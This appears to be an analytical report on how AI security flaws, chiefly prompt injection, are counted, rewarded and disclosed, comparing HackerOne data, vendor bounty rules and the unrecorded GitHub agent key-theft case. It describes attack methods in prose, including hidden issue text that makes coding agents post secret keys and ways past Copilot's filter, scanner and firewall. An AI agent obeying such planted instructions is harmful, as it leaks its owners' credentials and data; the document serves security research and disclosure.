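Prompt injection was unlikely to appear in that ranking. Ayala and Garcia sorted the flaws by CWE label, and the AI reports they studied run from September 2023 to February 2025. MITRE added CWE-1427, the label for prompt injection, only in November 2024, so for most of that period a finder would have had to choose another label.

These three studies of open-source software are also not fully independent, because they all relied on huntr. Ayala and Garcia took all their reports from it, Wang and colleagues took 348 of their 529 vulnerabilities from it, and Ma and colleagues used its list of targets to choose which components to study. Because huntr covers software that anyone can download, a flaw such as EchoLeak, in an assistant that runs only on its vendor's servers, had almost no chance of being included in any of the three studies.

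### Growth at HackerOne

HackerOne (2025), which publishes annual statistics on its customers' programmes, announced that valid reports of prompt injection had risen by 540% in the year to June 2025, compared with 210% for valid AI reports of all kinds. It called prompt injection the fastest-growing threat in AI security.

The announcement doesn't include the number of AI reports for either year. A 540% rise could mean an increase from 5 reports to 32 or from 500 to 3,200. In the first case, one researcher could account for the whole increase. Without a starting number, readers also can't tell whether the fastest-growing kind of flaw is common.

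Bounty payments allow a rough estimate of the number of paid AI reports. SecurityBrief US puts the bounties for AI vulnerabilities in 2025 at more than $2.1 million. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) gives a total of $81 million for all bounties and an average of $1,090 per bounty. At that average, $2.1 million would pay for about 1,900 AI reports, or roughly 2% of the year's 84,900 valid reports. At $250 each, about what companies pay for a minor bug, it would pay for about 8,400. Both estimates are lower than the 13,197 valid reports HackerOne counted that year for cross-site scripting, an old web flaw. Neither estimate includes unpaid AI reports, and there could be many of them.

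In 2025, 1,121 programmes included AI in their scope or received a valid AI report, up 270% from about 300 the year before. Valid AI reports grew more slowly, by about 210%, so the average programme received about 16% fewer of them. Total rewards for AI flaws rose by 339%, which raised the average payment per valid report by about 42%.

Panellists in HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report* gave similar explanations. They said companies had connected AI to far more of their business functions, put more AI products in scope and paid more for findings. These changes would raise the number of reports even if AI products had become no easier to attack.

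HackerOne's next report suggests that the surge in AI reports ended in mid-2025. HackerOne (2026) says that valid AI reports grew by 222% in two years. Combined with the earlier figure, this implies that for every 100 valid AI reports in 2024, there were 310 in 2025 and 322 in 2026, a rise of only 4% in the latest year. Valid reports of all kinds rose by about 9% over the same period, to 92,194.

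That conclusion holds only if HackerOne counted AI reports the same way both times, which is doubtful. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in an interview, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), that the number of programmes with AI in scope had doubled in two years. The 2025 report put the increase at nearly fourfold in one year. The older figure also included programmes that merely received a valid AI report, which may explain the discrepancy. HackerOne may also have changed what it counts as an AI report.

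The 2026 summary lists system prompt leakage first, in place of prompt injection. System prompt leakage, in which a user gets the model to reveal the developer's hidden instructions, is up 557% in two years, followed by misinformation (455%) and improper output handling (264%). Shifat and colleagues found no advisories in only two categories, system prompt leakage and misinformation. A project has little reason to publish an advisory when a model repeats its instructions or states something false, but a company may well pay for a report about it.

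New categories probably account for some of this growth too. HackerOne's 2025 report used an older edition of OWASP's list, which had no entry for system prompt leakage. OWASP added one in its 2025 edition. A researcher who made a chatbot reveal its instructions in early 2024 would have had to file the finding under another category, perhaps sensitive information disclosure. Unless HackerOne relabelled the old reports, the count for system prompt leakage started near zero.

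HackerOne's AI figures also include problems that a CVE count would mostly leave out. In the 2025 report, 65% of the increase came from security issues, such as prompt injection and exposed endpoints, and 35% from safety issues, such as unethical uses of a model.

HackerOne also has a commercial interest in the growth rates. When it launched a product that tests AI systems for prompt injection, its press release cited the 540% rise as a reason to buy such testing. The figure may be accurate, but the company had good reason to choose the percentage over the count.

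### Attempts in live traffic

Check Point, another security company, monitors the prompts that its customers' staff and systems send to AI products. Detections of longer malicious prompts rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of all observed prompts, according to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026). Check Point Research takes this as a sign that indirect prompt injection is increasing, because instructions hidden in a document or web page tend to be longer than those a user types.

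Length is a weak clue, and a detection only means that a filter raised an alarm. Some alarms are probably false, and others may come from researchers testing their own systems. Three months is also a short period for seeing a trend. Still, if even a small part of that 1% consists of real attacks, attackers try prompt injection far more often than one would guess from the few dozen CVE records about it.

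The two kinds of count can differ this much because a vulnerability gets one record no matter how many people exploit it. A thousand malicious emails aimed at the same assistant would add a thousand detections but at most one CVE record, and none if the vendor regards susceptibility to such emails as a known limit of language models.

### Why finders favour prompt injection

Of the researchers who answered HackerOne's 2025 survey question about AI skills, 82% were learning prompt injection and 21% were learning to test MCP. Part of the gap is because the protocol was less than a year old at the time. Prompt injection also has practical advantages for researchers who are paid for reports.

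A researcher can demonstrate prompt injection with an account, some text and a screenshot of the model following instructions in the text. Demonstrating tool misuse takes more work, because the researcher needs an agent connected to tools that can cause harm, and permission to let it cause some. To show that a shop's customer-service agent will refund orders that never existed, someone has to make a real shop pay out or build a convincing copy of its system. The shop may object to paying, and the vendor may say that results from a copy don't apply to the original.

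Prompt injection is also easier to report because it has a familiar name. OWASP puts it first on its list, so a triage worker who has never seen the product will recognise the problem. A report that an agent combined two permitted actions in a harmful order needs a long explanation before anyone can judge it, and may look like a complaint about the product's design.

The available categories also affect which attacks are reported most. HackerOne sorts AI reports under OWASP's headings. In the edition it used in 2025, prompt injection came first and no heading was called tool misuse. The nearest were "insecure plugin design" and "excessive agency", which describe a developer's choices rather than an attack. A researcher who has just seen an agent obey a typed instruction will naturally choose prompt injection.

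A form that allows only one label per report can undercount some kinds of attack. In Shifat and colleagues' sample, 10 of the 18 advisories on prompt injection also illustrated excessive agency. If the finders had been limited to one label and had chosen prompt injection each time, the count for excessive agency would have fallen from 20 to 10, even though the flaws were the same.

Money also influences where finders look for flaws. HackerOne studied 68 cases in which a programme cut its bounties by at least a fifth, and valid reports fell by an average of 22% over the next 12 weeks. Williams concludes in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* that researchers go where rewards are strong and consistent. As payments for AI flaws rose in 2025, the easiest flaw to demonstrate was an obvious place to start.

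This preference may be weakening. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 68% of researchers said that AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties, and 72% said their fastest-growing category was business logic flaws, which let someone abuse a process that works as its developers wrote it. Sprague's first example was abuse of a refund process. If an AI agent runs the refunds, the same finding is tool misuse, but it may not be counted in AI statistics if the researcher files it under business logic.

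### What distorts the counts

Keyword filters can include irrelevant records and miss relevant ones. Of the 295 advisories that Shifat and colleagues found by keyword, 35 concerned packages unrelated to language models. They could correct this by hand, but they could not recover advisories that used none of their keywords.

Girnus and colleagues' figures for MCP have a similar discrepancy. They count 102 records for MCP servers, with 95 from 2025 and none from 2024. The other seven should not date from earlier years, because Anthropic released the protocol only in November 2024. Some of the seven may be records from January 2026 included by mistake, or "MCP" may have matched an unrelated product with the same initials.

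Girnus and colleagues' eight categories overlap, so their counts add up to 8,204 records, or 135% of the real total. For example, a flaw in an agent's MCP server can count as agentic AI, as an LLM tool and as an MCP flaw. Adding the agentic and MCP figures to get a total for agents would therefore count some records twice.

Studies may also use the same name for very different things. "Supply chain" accounts for 1.9% of AI records in Girnus and colleagues' count, 44% of Shifat and colleagues' sample and about two thirds of Maugeri's AI-relevant records. Girnus and colleagues reserve the term for package managers, model registries and similar infrastructure, while Maugeri applies it to any ordinary vulnerability in the software behind an AI product.

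A single audit can change a whole year's figures. AI-related CVE records rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, mainly because Google systematically searched its machine-learning framework, TensorFlow, for flaws. Girnus and colleagues call that spike artificial. TensorFlow had not become more dangerous, and a framework may well be safer to use if its maker looks for flaws and publishes them. A project that publishes many flaws, as the open-source agent OpenClaw has done, can raise the figures for agents in the same way.

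Growth in AI-related records slowed from 129% in 2024 to 34.6% in 2025, according to a table by Girnus and colleagues, although they describe the 2025 growth as an acceleration. They also believe that this growth is different because it is spread over many products, which is plausible.

Competitions, like audits, direct researchers' attention to particular products. Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for breaking into products on stage, added a category for AI infrastructure in Berlin in 2025, with an Nvidia server program among the targets. Girnus and colleagues, whose employer runs the bounty programme behind Pwn2Own, expect this to lead to more vulnerability records for such software, because earlier additions to the contest had that effect. Nvidia products already account for 15 of the 35 AI flaws reported to the programme.

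Automated finders add to the imbalance. Williams reports that AI-driven "hackbots" sent HackerOne more than 1,100 reports in the year to June 2025. Nearly half were valid, and 78% of the valid ones were cross-site scripting, which follows patterns that software can easily detect. By autumn 2026, the effect had reached public disclosures. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that monthly CVE disclosures had doubled during the year and that half of the flaws found by AI allow an attacker to run code remotely. A rise in reports of remote code execution flaws may therefore reflect what the tools are good at finding.

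Even large growth figures are therefore hard to interpret. The security company Kaspersky says the number of recorded vulnerabilities in AI services increased tenfold in six months, Gibson (2026) reports in *AI vulnerabilities grew 10-fold in the first half of this year*. Girnus and colleagues had forecast growth of 31% to 69% in AI records for the whole of 2026. Their forecast may have been too low. But Kaspersky's figure covers AI and LLM services, a narrower group than Girnus and colleagues' records, half of which concern graphics hardware. A tenfold rise is also much easier from a small base.

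All these counts depend on somebody having written a record, but much of the discussion about AI security takes place elsewhere. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) used keywords and a trained classifier to search GitHub and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and found 312,868 security discussions. Fewer than 0.1% of them, or about 300 at most, had a CVE identifier. Many of the discussions will be questions, duplicates or false alarms, so the number of missing vulnerabilities is far smaller than 312,000. But if only one discussion in a hundred described a real and separate flaw, there would still be ten times as many flaws as identifiers.

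### NVD's decision to label fewer records

Until 2026, NVD aimed to analyse every CVE record and add a severity score and a list of affected products. NIST, which runs the database, ended that policy on 15 April (NIST, 2026). CVE submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, said that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

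NIST now prioritizes records that meet certain criteria, especially those about critical software or about flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Other new records still appear in the database, but are marked "lowest priority" and have no date for analysis. NIST also moved its whole backlog from before March 2026 into a "not scheduled" category. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to analyze a particular record, and it will do so if it has the staff.

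Many AI tools are young open-source projects that few government offices rely on, so their records are likely to fall into the low-priority group. This would make future counts less reliable, because researchers use the labels NIST adds to find and sort records. Ma and colleagues, for example, searched NVD by its list of affected products. If NIST hadn't filled in the product's name for an agent flaw published in 2026, a repeat of their study in 2027 could miss the flaw unless GitHub's database or another one included it.

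Open-source AI flaws were already hard to find in NVD. Ayala and Garcia found that 44.4% of the CVE identifiers in their collection of AI bounty reports were missing from it. They attribute the gap partly to a slowdown at NIST in 2024.

A chart based on NVD's labels could show a fall in one type of AI flaw after April 2026 even if finders reported it more than ever. To avoid this mistake, a researcher would have to compare only records that CNAs labelled themselves, and CNAs vary in how carefully they label.

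NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. The EchoLeak record shows two scores, but the record of a similar flaw published today would normally show only the vendor's.

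## Which AI flaws will vendors accept and pay for?

The number of AI flaws recorded also depends on which reports vendors will consider. Vendors that mention AI in their disclosure policies nearly always accept reports that an attacker reached someone else's data. Far fewer accept reports that a model broke its own content rules or stated something false. Agents complicate this division, because the same hidden text that makes a chatbot give an odd answer can make an agent leak a file.

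### The policies of 264 vendors

At the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Piao and colleagues presented the first systematic study of how disclosure policies treat AI flaws. Their 264 companies came from nine of Gartner's product categories, including model providers, AI coding assistants and data-science platforms. They searched for each company's policy using the main bounty platforms, search engines and security.txt files, where websites can list a security contact. They found 168 policy documents, and their data run to August 2025.

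They then searched the documents for AI terms from published glossaries. Only 48 of the 264 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers divided the relevant text from these vendors into 422 passages and labelled each one by subject. Two of them separately labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement.

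Of the 264 vendors, 40% pay for valid reports, 16% have a policy but pay nothing, 8% give only a contact address, and 36% have no channel for reports. Only 8% of model providers lack a channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data-science and machine-learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that attackers may find these platforms harder to reach than a public chatbot.

The study also sorts vendors into three profiles. The 46 vendors in the "proactive" profile tell finders what to do with reports of AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, encourage such reports. Another 29, including Apple and Nvidia, add AI products or types of AI flaw to their existing policies. The other eight, which at the time included OpenAI and GitHub, send the reports to a separate channel that pays nothing.

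The 115 "silent" vendors have a reporting channel but don't mention AI in their policies. They may still act on an AI report. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had such a policy but fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code through its agent. Other silent vendors take reports through HackerOne or Bugcrowd, whose forms let the finder choose a category from OWASP's list. The finder still can't tell in advance whether the vendor will accept the report.

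Most of the 103 "restrictive" vendors have no channel for reporting any kind of flaw. Only seven have a channel and explicitly refuse AI reports, so the label exaggerates how many companies have decided against accepting such reports. The travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product as early as December 2018. The bank Nubank describes its exclusion of applications built on language models as temporary. The seven vendors that refuse AI reports and the 46 proactive vendors add up to 53, but the study counts only 48 vendors that mention AI, so the profile figures may be off by a few.

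Few vendors publish what they pay for AI flaws. Piao and colleagues found published rewards for AI flaws in 33 bounty programmes. Twenty of these paid the same for AI flaws as for other flaws of equal severity, nine paid more than they did for most other flaws, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than its top reward for other flaws.

### Broken security properties and model behaviour

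The 48 vendors' policies contain 140 mentions of particular types of AI flaw. A type is "in scope" if the policy accepts reports of it. The counts for eight of the types are:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a secret model) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
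| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (the model states something false) | 1 | 6 |

Data access and authorization flaws break a security property. If an assistant shows one customer another customer's files, it has breached confidentiality, and the vendor can confirm this without deciding how a model should behave. Reports of jailbreaking or hallucination concern model behaviour, so the vendor must first decide which answers are unacceptable, and then whether a bad answer harmed anyone.

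Model extraction is named for what an attacker does to a model, but it also breaks confidentiality, and the vendor is the victim. Google (2023) accepted attacks that extracted the exact architecture or weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of a confidential model, and excluded those that produced only an approximate copy. A company may have spent a lot of money to produce those weights.

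The labels explain part of the pattern, because a finder who reports "data access" is claiming harm, while "prompt injection" describes only the method of attack. A vendor that excludes prompt injection might still pay for the attack on the mailbox assistant as unauthorized data access, so the four exclusions don't prove that the four vendors would reject it.

The counts are also small, and one vendor can contribute to several rows. Still, data access and authorization together are mentioned as in scope 17 times and never as out of scope, while jailbreaking and hallucination are mentioned as in scope 4 times and out of scope 14 times. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The study has no separate category for tool misuse, so a finder would probably have to report it as an authorization or data access flaw.

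### Vendors' reasons for exclusion

Eight vendors in the study exclude findings with no demonstrable impact. Seven exclude what they consider expected behaviour, five exclude results they can't consistently reproduce, four accept risks they judge to be low, and two exclude flaws they can't directly fix.

The travel site Skyscanner calls some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models". This is reasonable for a chatbot that occasionally invents a fact, because the vendor learns nothing new from another example. Piao and colleagues make a comparison with spell-checkers, whose makers are not expected to stop them from improving the grammar of an abusive letter. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* similarly describe abuse risks as "often inherent to product features", and say that a company should usually add protections and keep the feature.

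The vendor decides which behaviour counts as expected, and users may expect something else. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "Accept Edits" mode in which it can run commands that move or delete files in the working folder without asking. Anthropic lists these commands in its documentation and makes users responsible for reviewing the commands they approve. If a hostile document made the agent delete a project in this mode, the owner would lose the files even though the permission system had worked as documented.

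Some vendors want to see a measurable security impact. Google objects to jailbreaks partly on the grounds that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". Getting a chatbot to write a rude poem harms nobody else, and bounty teams need some way to separate such reports from reports of theft. But a jailbreak that produces detailed help with a biological weapon could endanger many people, even though it affects no other user's account. OpenAI and Anthropic exclude jailbreaks from their public programmes but pay selected researchers to look for ones related to biological threats.

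Meta excludes some issues because they "cannot consistently be reproduced". Engineers can't easily test a fix for an attack they can't repeat, and an odd answer that appears once may be chance. But an attack can do harm without working every time. If a malicious email works one time in ten and 100 people's assistants read it, about ten of those people will lose data. A vendor could ask for a success rate over many tries, and OpenAI now does something similar.

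OpenAI excluded model safety issues from the bug bounty programme it opened in 2023. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quotes the company's explanation that these issues are not "discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Vendors normally pay bounties for information that leads to a fix. If users can reword a blocked jailbreak prompt in a minute, a vendor could keep paying for new versions without making the product much safer.

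This argument is weaker for agents, because repairs such as making mailbox access read-only work even when an attacker manipulates the model. A vendor can also limit payment to techniques that work across many prompts. Piao and colleagues note that statements like OpenAI's suggest companies are selling products they know they can never directly fix. Users have more reason to know about a permanent weakness than about one that will soon be fixed, but researchers are less motivated to document it if the bounty programme excludes it.

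GitHub accepts some low risks as a trade-off between security and usability. Some trade-off is unavoidable, because an agent that asked for approval at every step would be tedious to use. An accepted risk can grow if the vendor later gives the agent more tools.

### Current rules at four companies

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have all changed their rules since Piao and colleagues collected their data.

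Google opened a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. Its managers admitted that the scope of its earlier AI rewards "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The new programme sorts reports by what the attack achieves. The accepted effects include changing a victim's account or data, leaking sensitive information without the user's approval, stealing a model's parameters and persistently manipulating a victim's AI environment, according to *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, from the news digest Briefly. Reports of bad content go through each product's feedback function instead.

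*Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* includes two prompt injections among Google's examples of qualifying bugs. One is an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists prompt injections as out of scope, along with jailbreaks and alignment issues. The two reports are consistent if Google excludes injections that only change the model's text but pays for those that unlock a door or steal email.

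Google's highest standard reward is $20,000, for a flaw that lets an attacker change a victim's account or data through a flagship product, according to SecurityWeek. Flaws that let an attacker steal sensitive data earn up to $15,000 in flagship and standard products and up to $10,000 in the rest. Bonuses can bring the top payment to $30,000. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* lists a maximum of $5,000 for model theft, so vendors can pay much less for some types of flaw than others, even when they consistently accept them.

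Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer version of Copilot and pays $250 to $30,000. Researchers must test with a personal account, and the flaw must be at least "moderate" in severity. Microsoft typically pays nothing for a prompt injection that affects only the attacker, a leak of the system prompt, or a model that only appears to run code. It usually doesn't pay for content problems either, but researchers can report them under the heading "AI derived harm".

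How much Microsoft pays depends heavily on how it classifies the flaw. For a high-quality report, it pays $30,000 for a critical code injection, $20,000 for a command injection and $12,000 for an information disclosure. "Inference manipulation", which means steering a model's response, earns $8,000, though Microsoft offered up to $30,000 for it in late 2024. Microsoft removed "model manipulation" from the price list in September 2025 to match its severity classification for AI systems.

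Another exclusion may affect agents more. Microsoft typically doesn't pay for types of flaws for which it is "actively investigating broad mitigations". Prompt injection is an obvious candidate, so Microsoft could decline to pay for a serious agent flaw because it is already working on the general problem.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product in which Aim Labs found EchoLeak, had its own bounty with the same award range, but Microsoft opened it only to participants in a live hacking event, from 17 February to 18 March 2026. Other finders must rely on Microsoft's general rules, which have become broader. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that the company extended its bounties to more of its online domains and cloud services, and promised awards for flaws in third-party code even where no bounty existed.

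OpenAI now runs two public programmes. Its Security Bug Bounty covers conventional vulnerabilities. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that a critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex, can earn a base payment of up to $30,000. An exceptional one can earn up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. The midpoints of the payment ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average in November. OpenAI also pays more for high-quality reports, and says a reliable demonstration helps its engineers isolate the bug.

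OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for abuse and safety risks that may not count as security vulnerabilities. The program accepts reports of attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. It also accepts reports of other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents if the finder shows plausible and material harm. Researchers who test risks from MCP must follow the terms of any outside service involved, which may make it harder to test an agent with the tools its users connect.

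Jailbreaks remain out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes invites researchers to apply for private campaigns on particular harms. It may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a clear, separate fix. OpenAI has therefore changed its position on hijacked agents since 2023, but much less on jailbreaks.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays at most $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn that much, a finder must report a severe, consistently reproducible issue and recommend ways to deal with it. The $7,500 is a quarter of the ordinary maximum for a critical security flaw. OpenAI can move reports between its safety and security programmes, so a finder who can show that a hijack depends on an ordinary access-control failure has good reason to emphasize that failure.

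Anthropic (2026) closed its unpaid disclosure programme to new reports on 7 May and directed finders to its bug bounty. The bounty covers vulnerabilities in Anthropic's infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which finders can still email to the company.

An agent flaw can involve both the code and the model's responses. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-33516 · Anthropic · Claude-Code* (2025) describes one example, CVE-2025-55284 in Claude Code. Claude Code normally needs the user's approval to run a risky command, but its list of commands that needed no approval was too broad. An attacker who got hostile text into the agent's context could make it read a file and send the contents over the network without approval. The model followed the attacker's instructions, but Anthropic's code was also at fault because it should have stopped the command.

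Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, a separate scheme, offers up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of prompts. The jailbreak must get past Anthropic's safety filters and produce detailed, harmful information about biological threats. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Those accepted get free access to a test version of Anthropic's latest model and the set of harmful questions that the jailbreak must get it to answer.

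Even a finding that fits the rules may now be hard to submit, because AI-assisted reports have overwhelmed some programmes. Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after receiving many such reports. According to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, Google went further and stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source software bounty, which excludes valid reports too.

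More researchers are also earning rewards. Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports* says Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 people in the latest year, up from $17 million to 344 people the year before. The average per person fell by 28%, from about $49,400 to $35,600. These figures cover all Microsoft products, so they don't show whether rewards for AI flaws rose or fell.

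### A stolen file and a false answer

Suppose a user's AI agent can read her email and files and send messages. An attacker sends her an email with hidden text that makes the agent forward a private contract to the attacker without her approval. The attack works seven times in ten.

In a second case, the attacker's email affects only the agent's answer. When the woman asks for a supplier's bank details, the agent gives her the attacker's account number. No file leaves her account, and the agent changes nothing.

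The four companies' rules would probably lead to these results:

| Company | The agent forwards the contract | The agent gives a false account number |
|---|---|---|
| Google | accepted, up to $15,000 | probably excluded |
| Microsoft (consumer Copilot) | probably accepted, $12,000 or more if critical | uncertain, up to $8,000 |
| OpenAI | accepted, up to $7,500 | normally excluded, but open to argument |
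| Anthropic | accepted if its code failed to enforce a limit, otherwise uncertain | probably excluded |

Google's rules cover the stolen contract most clearly, because one of their examples is almost the same attack. The $15,000 limit applies whether the agent is a flagship or a standard product. If the attacker also made a flagship agent delete the contract, the limit would rise to $20,000, because Google pays more for changes to a victim's data.

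Microsoft's exclusion for injections that affect only the attacker wouldn't apply, since the victim is someone else. Its price list has no entry called "prompt injection". The $12,000 is for a critical information disclosure with a high-quality report. Microsoft first labeled EchoLeak a command injection, and if it put the stolen contract in that category, the reward could reach $20,000. Microsoft pays the highest award when a report fits several categories. It could also pay nothing if it considers prompt injection a problem it is already investigating broad mitigations for.

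OpenAI would accept the attack because it works 70% of the time. If the same email worked only 30% of the time, it would fall below OpenAI's threshold, even though the attacker would gain just as much from each success. The finder could keep rewording the email until it worked more often, but would have to use test accounts.

Anthropic's decision would depend on why the agent could send the contract. If a bug let the agent send it without asking for the required permission, the case would resemble CVE-2025-55284. If the woman had already allowed the agent to send any file to anyone, Anthropic could reasonably say that its code worked as intended and that the problem was the model's response.

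The false account number is harder to classify, although it could cost the woman more than the contract. Google's 2023 rules excluded incorrect output without a "compelling attack scenario" or a feasible path to harm, and a planted account number seems to pass that test. The newer programme requires one of its listed effects, and a single false answer doesn't clearly match any of them. If the attacker planted the number in the agent's memory so that it appeared in every later conversation, the finder could argue that this was persistent manipulation of the victim's AI environment.

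At Microsoft, the finder could report the false answer as inference manipulation, because the attacker steered the model's response to another user. Microsoft could instead treat it as a content problem and pay nothing. OpenAI's rule on hijacked agents requires a harmful action or a leak. The finder could still appeal to OpenAI's case-by-case clause by showing how the false number leads directly to a lost payment and suggesting a specific repair, such as having the agent show which email each bank detail came from. Anthropic excludes hallucinations. A planted falsehood isn't quite a hallucination, but the fault would still be in the model's answer.

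If nobody sent a hostile email and the model made up the account number, the woman's payment would still go to the wrong account, but the finder would have a much weaker case at all four companies. Google would want the report through the product's feedback function, Anthropic would want it by email, and Microsoft has its "AI derived harm" category.

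## Why do some confirmed flaws never get a public record?

Three vendors paid the security researcher Aonan Guan for showing that strangers could make AI agents on GitHub leak secret keys. Guan first found the problem in Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, then worked with researchers from Johns Hopkins University to verify it in Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three vendors confirmed the findings, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. But when Guan went public in April 2026, none of the vendors had assigned a CVE identifier or issued an advisory, as Lyons reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (2026).

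### How the three agents leaked keys

Strangers can send text to a software project on GitHub mainly by opening an issue, which is a bug report or a request, or a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code. GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, can start a job on a temporary machine when either arrives. If the job runs an AI agent, the machine usually holds the keys the agent needs, such as one for the project's paid access to a language model and a token for making changes on GitHub.

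The attack works the same way in all three agents, as Guan explains in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). The attacker puts instructions in an issue, a comment or a pull request title. The agent reads them as part of its normal work, collects keys from the machine and posts them where the attacker can read them, for example in a public comment. The attacker needs no server, because everything happens on GitHub.

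The Claude and Gemini agents can start as soon as the attacker posts the text. Copilot Agent starts only when someone at the project assigns it the issue. But the attacker can hide the instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display, so whoever assigns the issue sees only a harmless request.

Copilot Agent had three extra defences, and Guan got past all of them. A filter removed keys from the environment in which the agent ran commands, but it didn't cover the other programs on the machine. A scanner checked the agent's code changes for keys before they left the machine, but it didn't detect encoded keys. A firewall blocked most outside addresses, but it had to let the agent send its work to GitHub.

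| | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal task | checks pull requests for security flaws | works on issues | writes code for issues assigned to it |
| Bounty | $100 in November 2025 | $1,337 | $500 in March 2026 |
| Vendor's response | rated it critical (9.4) | accepted the report | closed the report, then reopened it |
| Known change | blocked one command and updated the documentation | added protective wording to the agent's instructions | none, though GitHub was "exploring" restrictions |

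The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* calls Google's payment undisclosed, but Guan's write-up gives the amount.

Anthropic's and Google's fixes were narrow. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's tool would still work in principle with different wording, but had not tried a full bypass after the fix. Google's agent kept the same tools.

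It is unclear how many projects were exposed. By default, GitHub withholds secret keys from jobs triggered by an outsider's pull request, and a project has to change its settings to share them. Guan says some projects do this but gives no number.

### Records that have appeared since

Google published an advisory on Gemini CLI on 24 April 2026, according to GitLab's *Remote Code Execution via workspace trust and tool allowlisting bypasses* (2026). This was nine days after Guan's write-up. The advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *Remote Code Execution via workspace trust and tool allowlisting bypasses*, covers two problems. When the agent ran in an automated job, it trusted settings files that an attacker could have supplied. In one mode, it also ignored the user's detailed list of permitted commands, so a prompt injection could make it run commands that weren't on the list. The second problem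 is close to Guan's finding, but the advisory credits other researchers.

A CVE record followed on 24 June with the maximum severity score of 10. Its description, in the CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), mentions only the malicious settings file. Someone searching CVE descriptions for prompt injection would miss the record, even though the linked advisory lists prompt injection as a way to attack the tool.

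Guan's Claude finding still seems to have no CVE record. A related flaw in Claude Code Action, another Anthropic tool for GitHub, may not have one either. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in agentic world* (2026) explains that Anthropic had removed keys from the environment where the agent ran commands, but had not isolated the tool that reads files. Hostile text in an issue could therefore make the agent read a key from a system file. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May. Microsoft's post gives the fixed version, 2.1.128, but no CVE identifier.

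Advisory databases do include flaws in Anthropic's tools. OSV's *Malicious MCP Server Configuration in PRs Enables Remote Code Execution* (2026), a June advisory on Claude Code Action, describes another way for a pull request to run code and leak keys. A general refusal to publish flaws in such tools therefore doesn't explain the missing records.

### Do Guan's findings meet the CVE definition?

The current version of the CVE Program's rules, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. It doesn't change existing identifiers, but it would apply to a new request for an identifier for one of Guan's findings. Most of the rules on what counts as a vulnerability are recommendations, which a CNA isn't required to follow.

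The theft of a key clearly harms confidentiality, which is one part of the definition of a vulnerability. Another part is the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy", which depends partly on what the vendor has promised. Anthropic warns in its documentation that its review tool is not hardened against prompt injection and that projects should use it only on pull requests they trust. Anthropic could say that a project that let strangers trigger the tool had ignored the policy. But it updated this part of the documentation after Guan's report, so projects that had already installed the tool may never have seen the warning.

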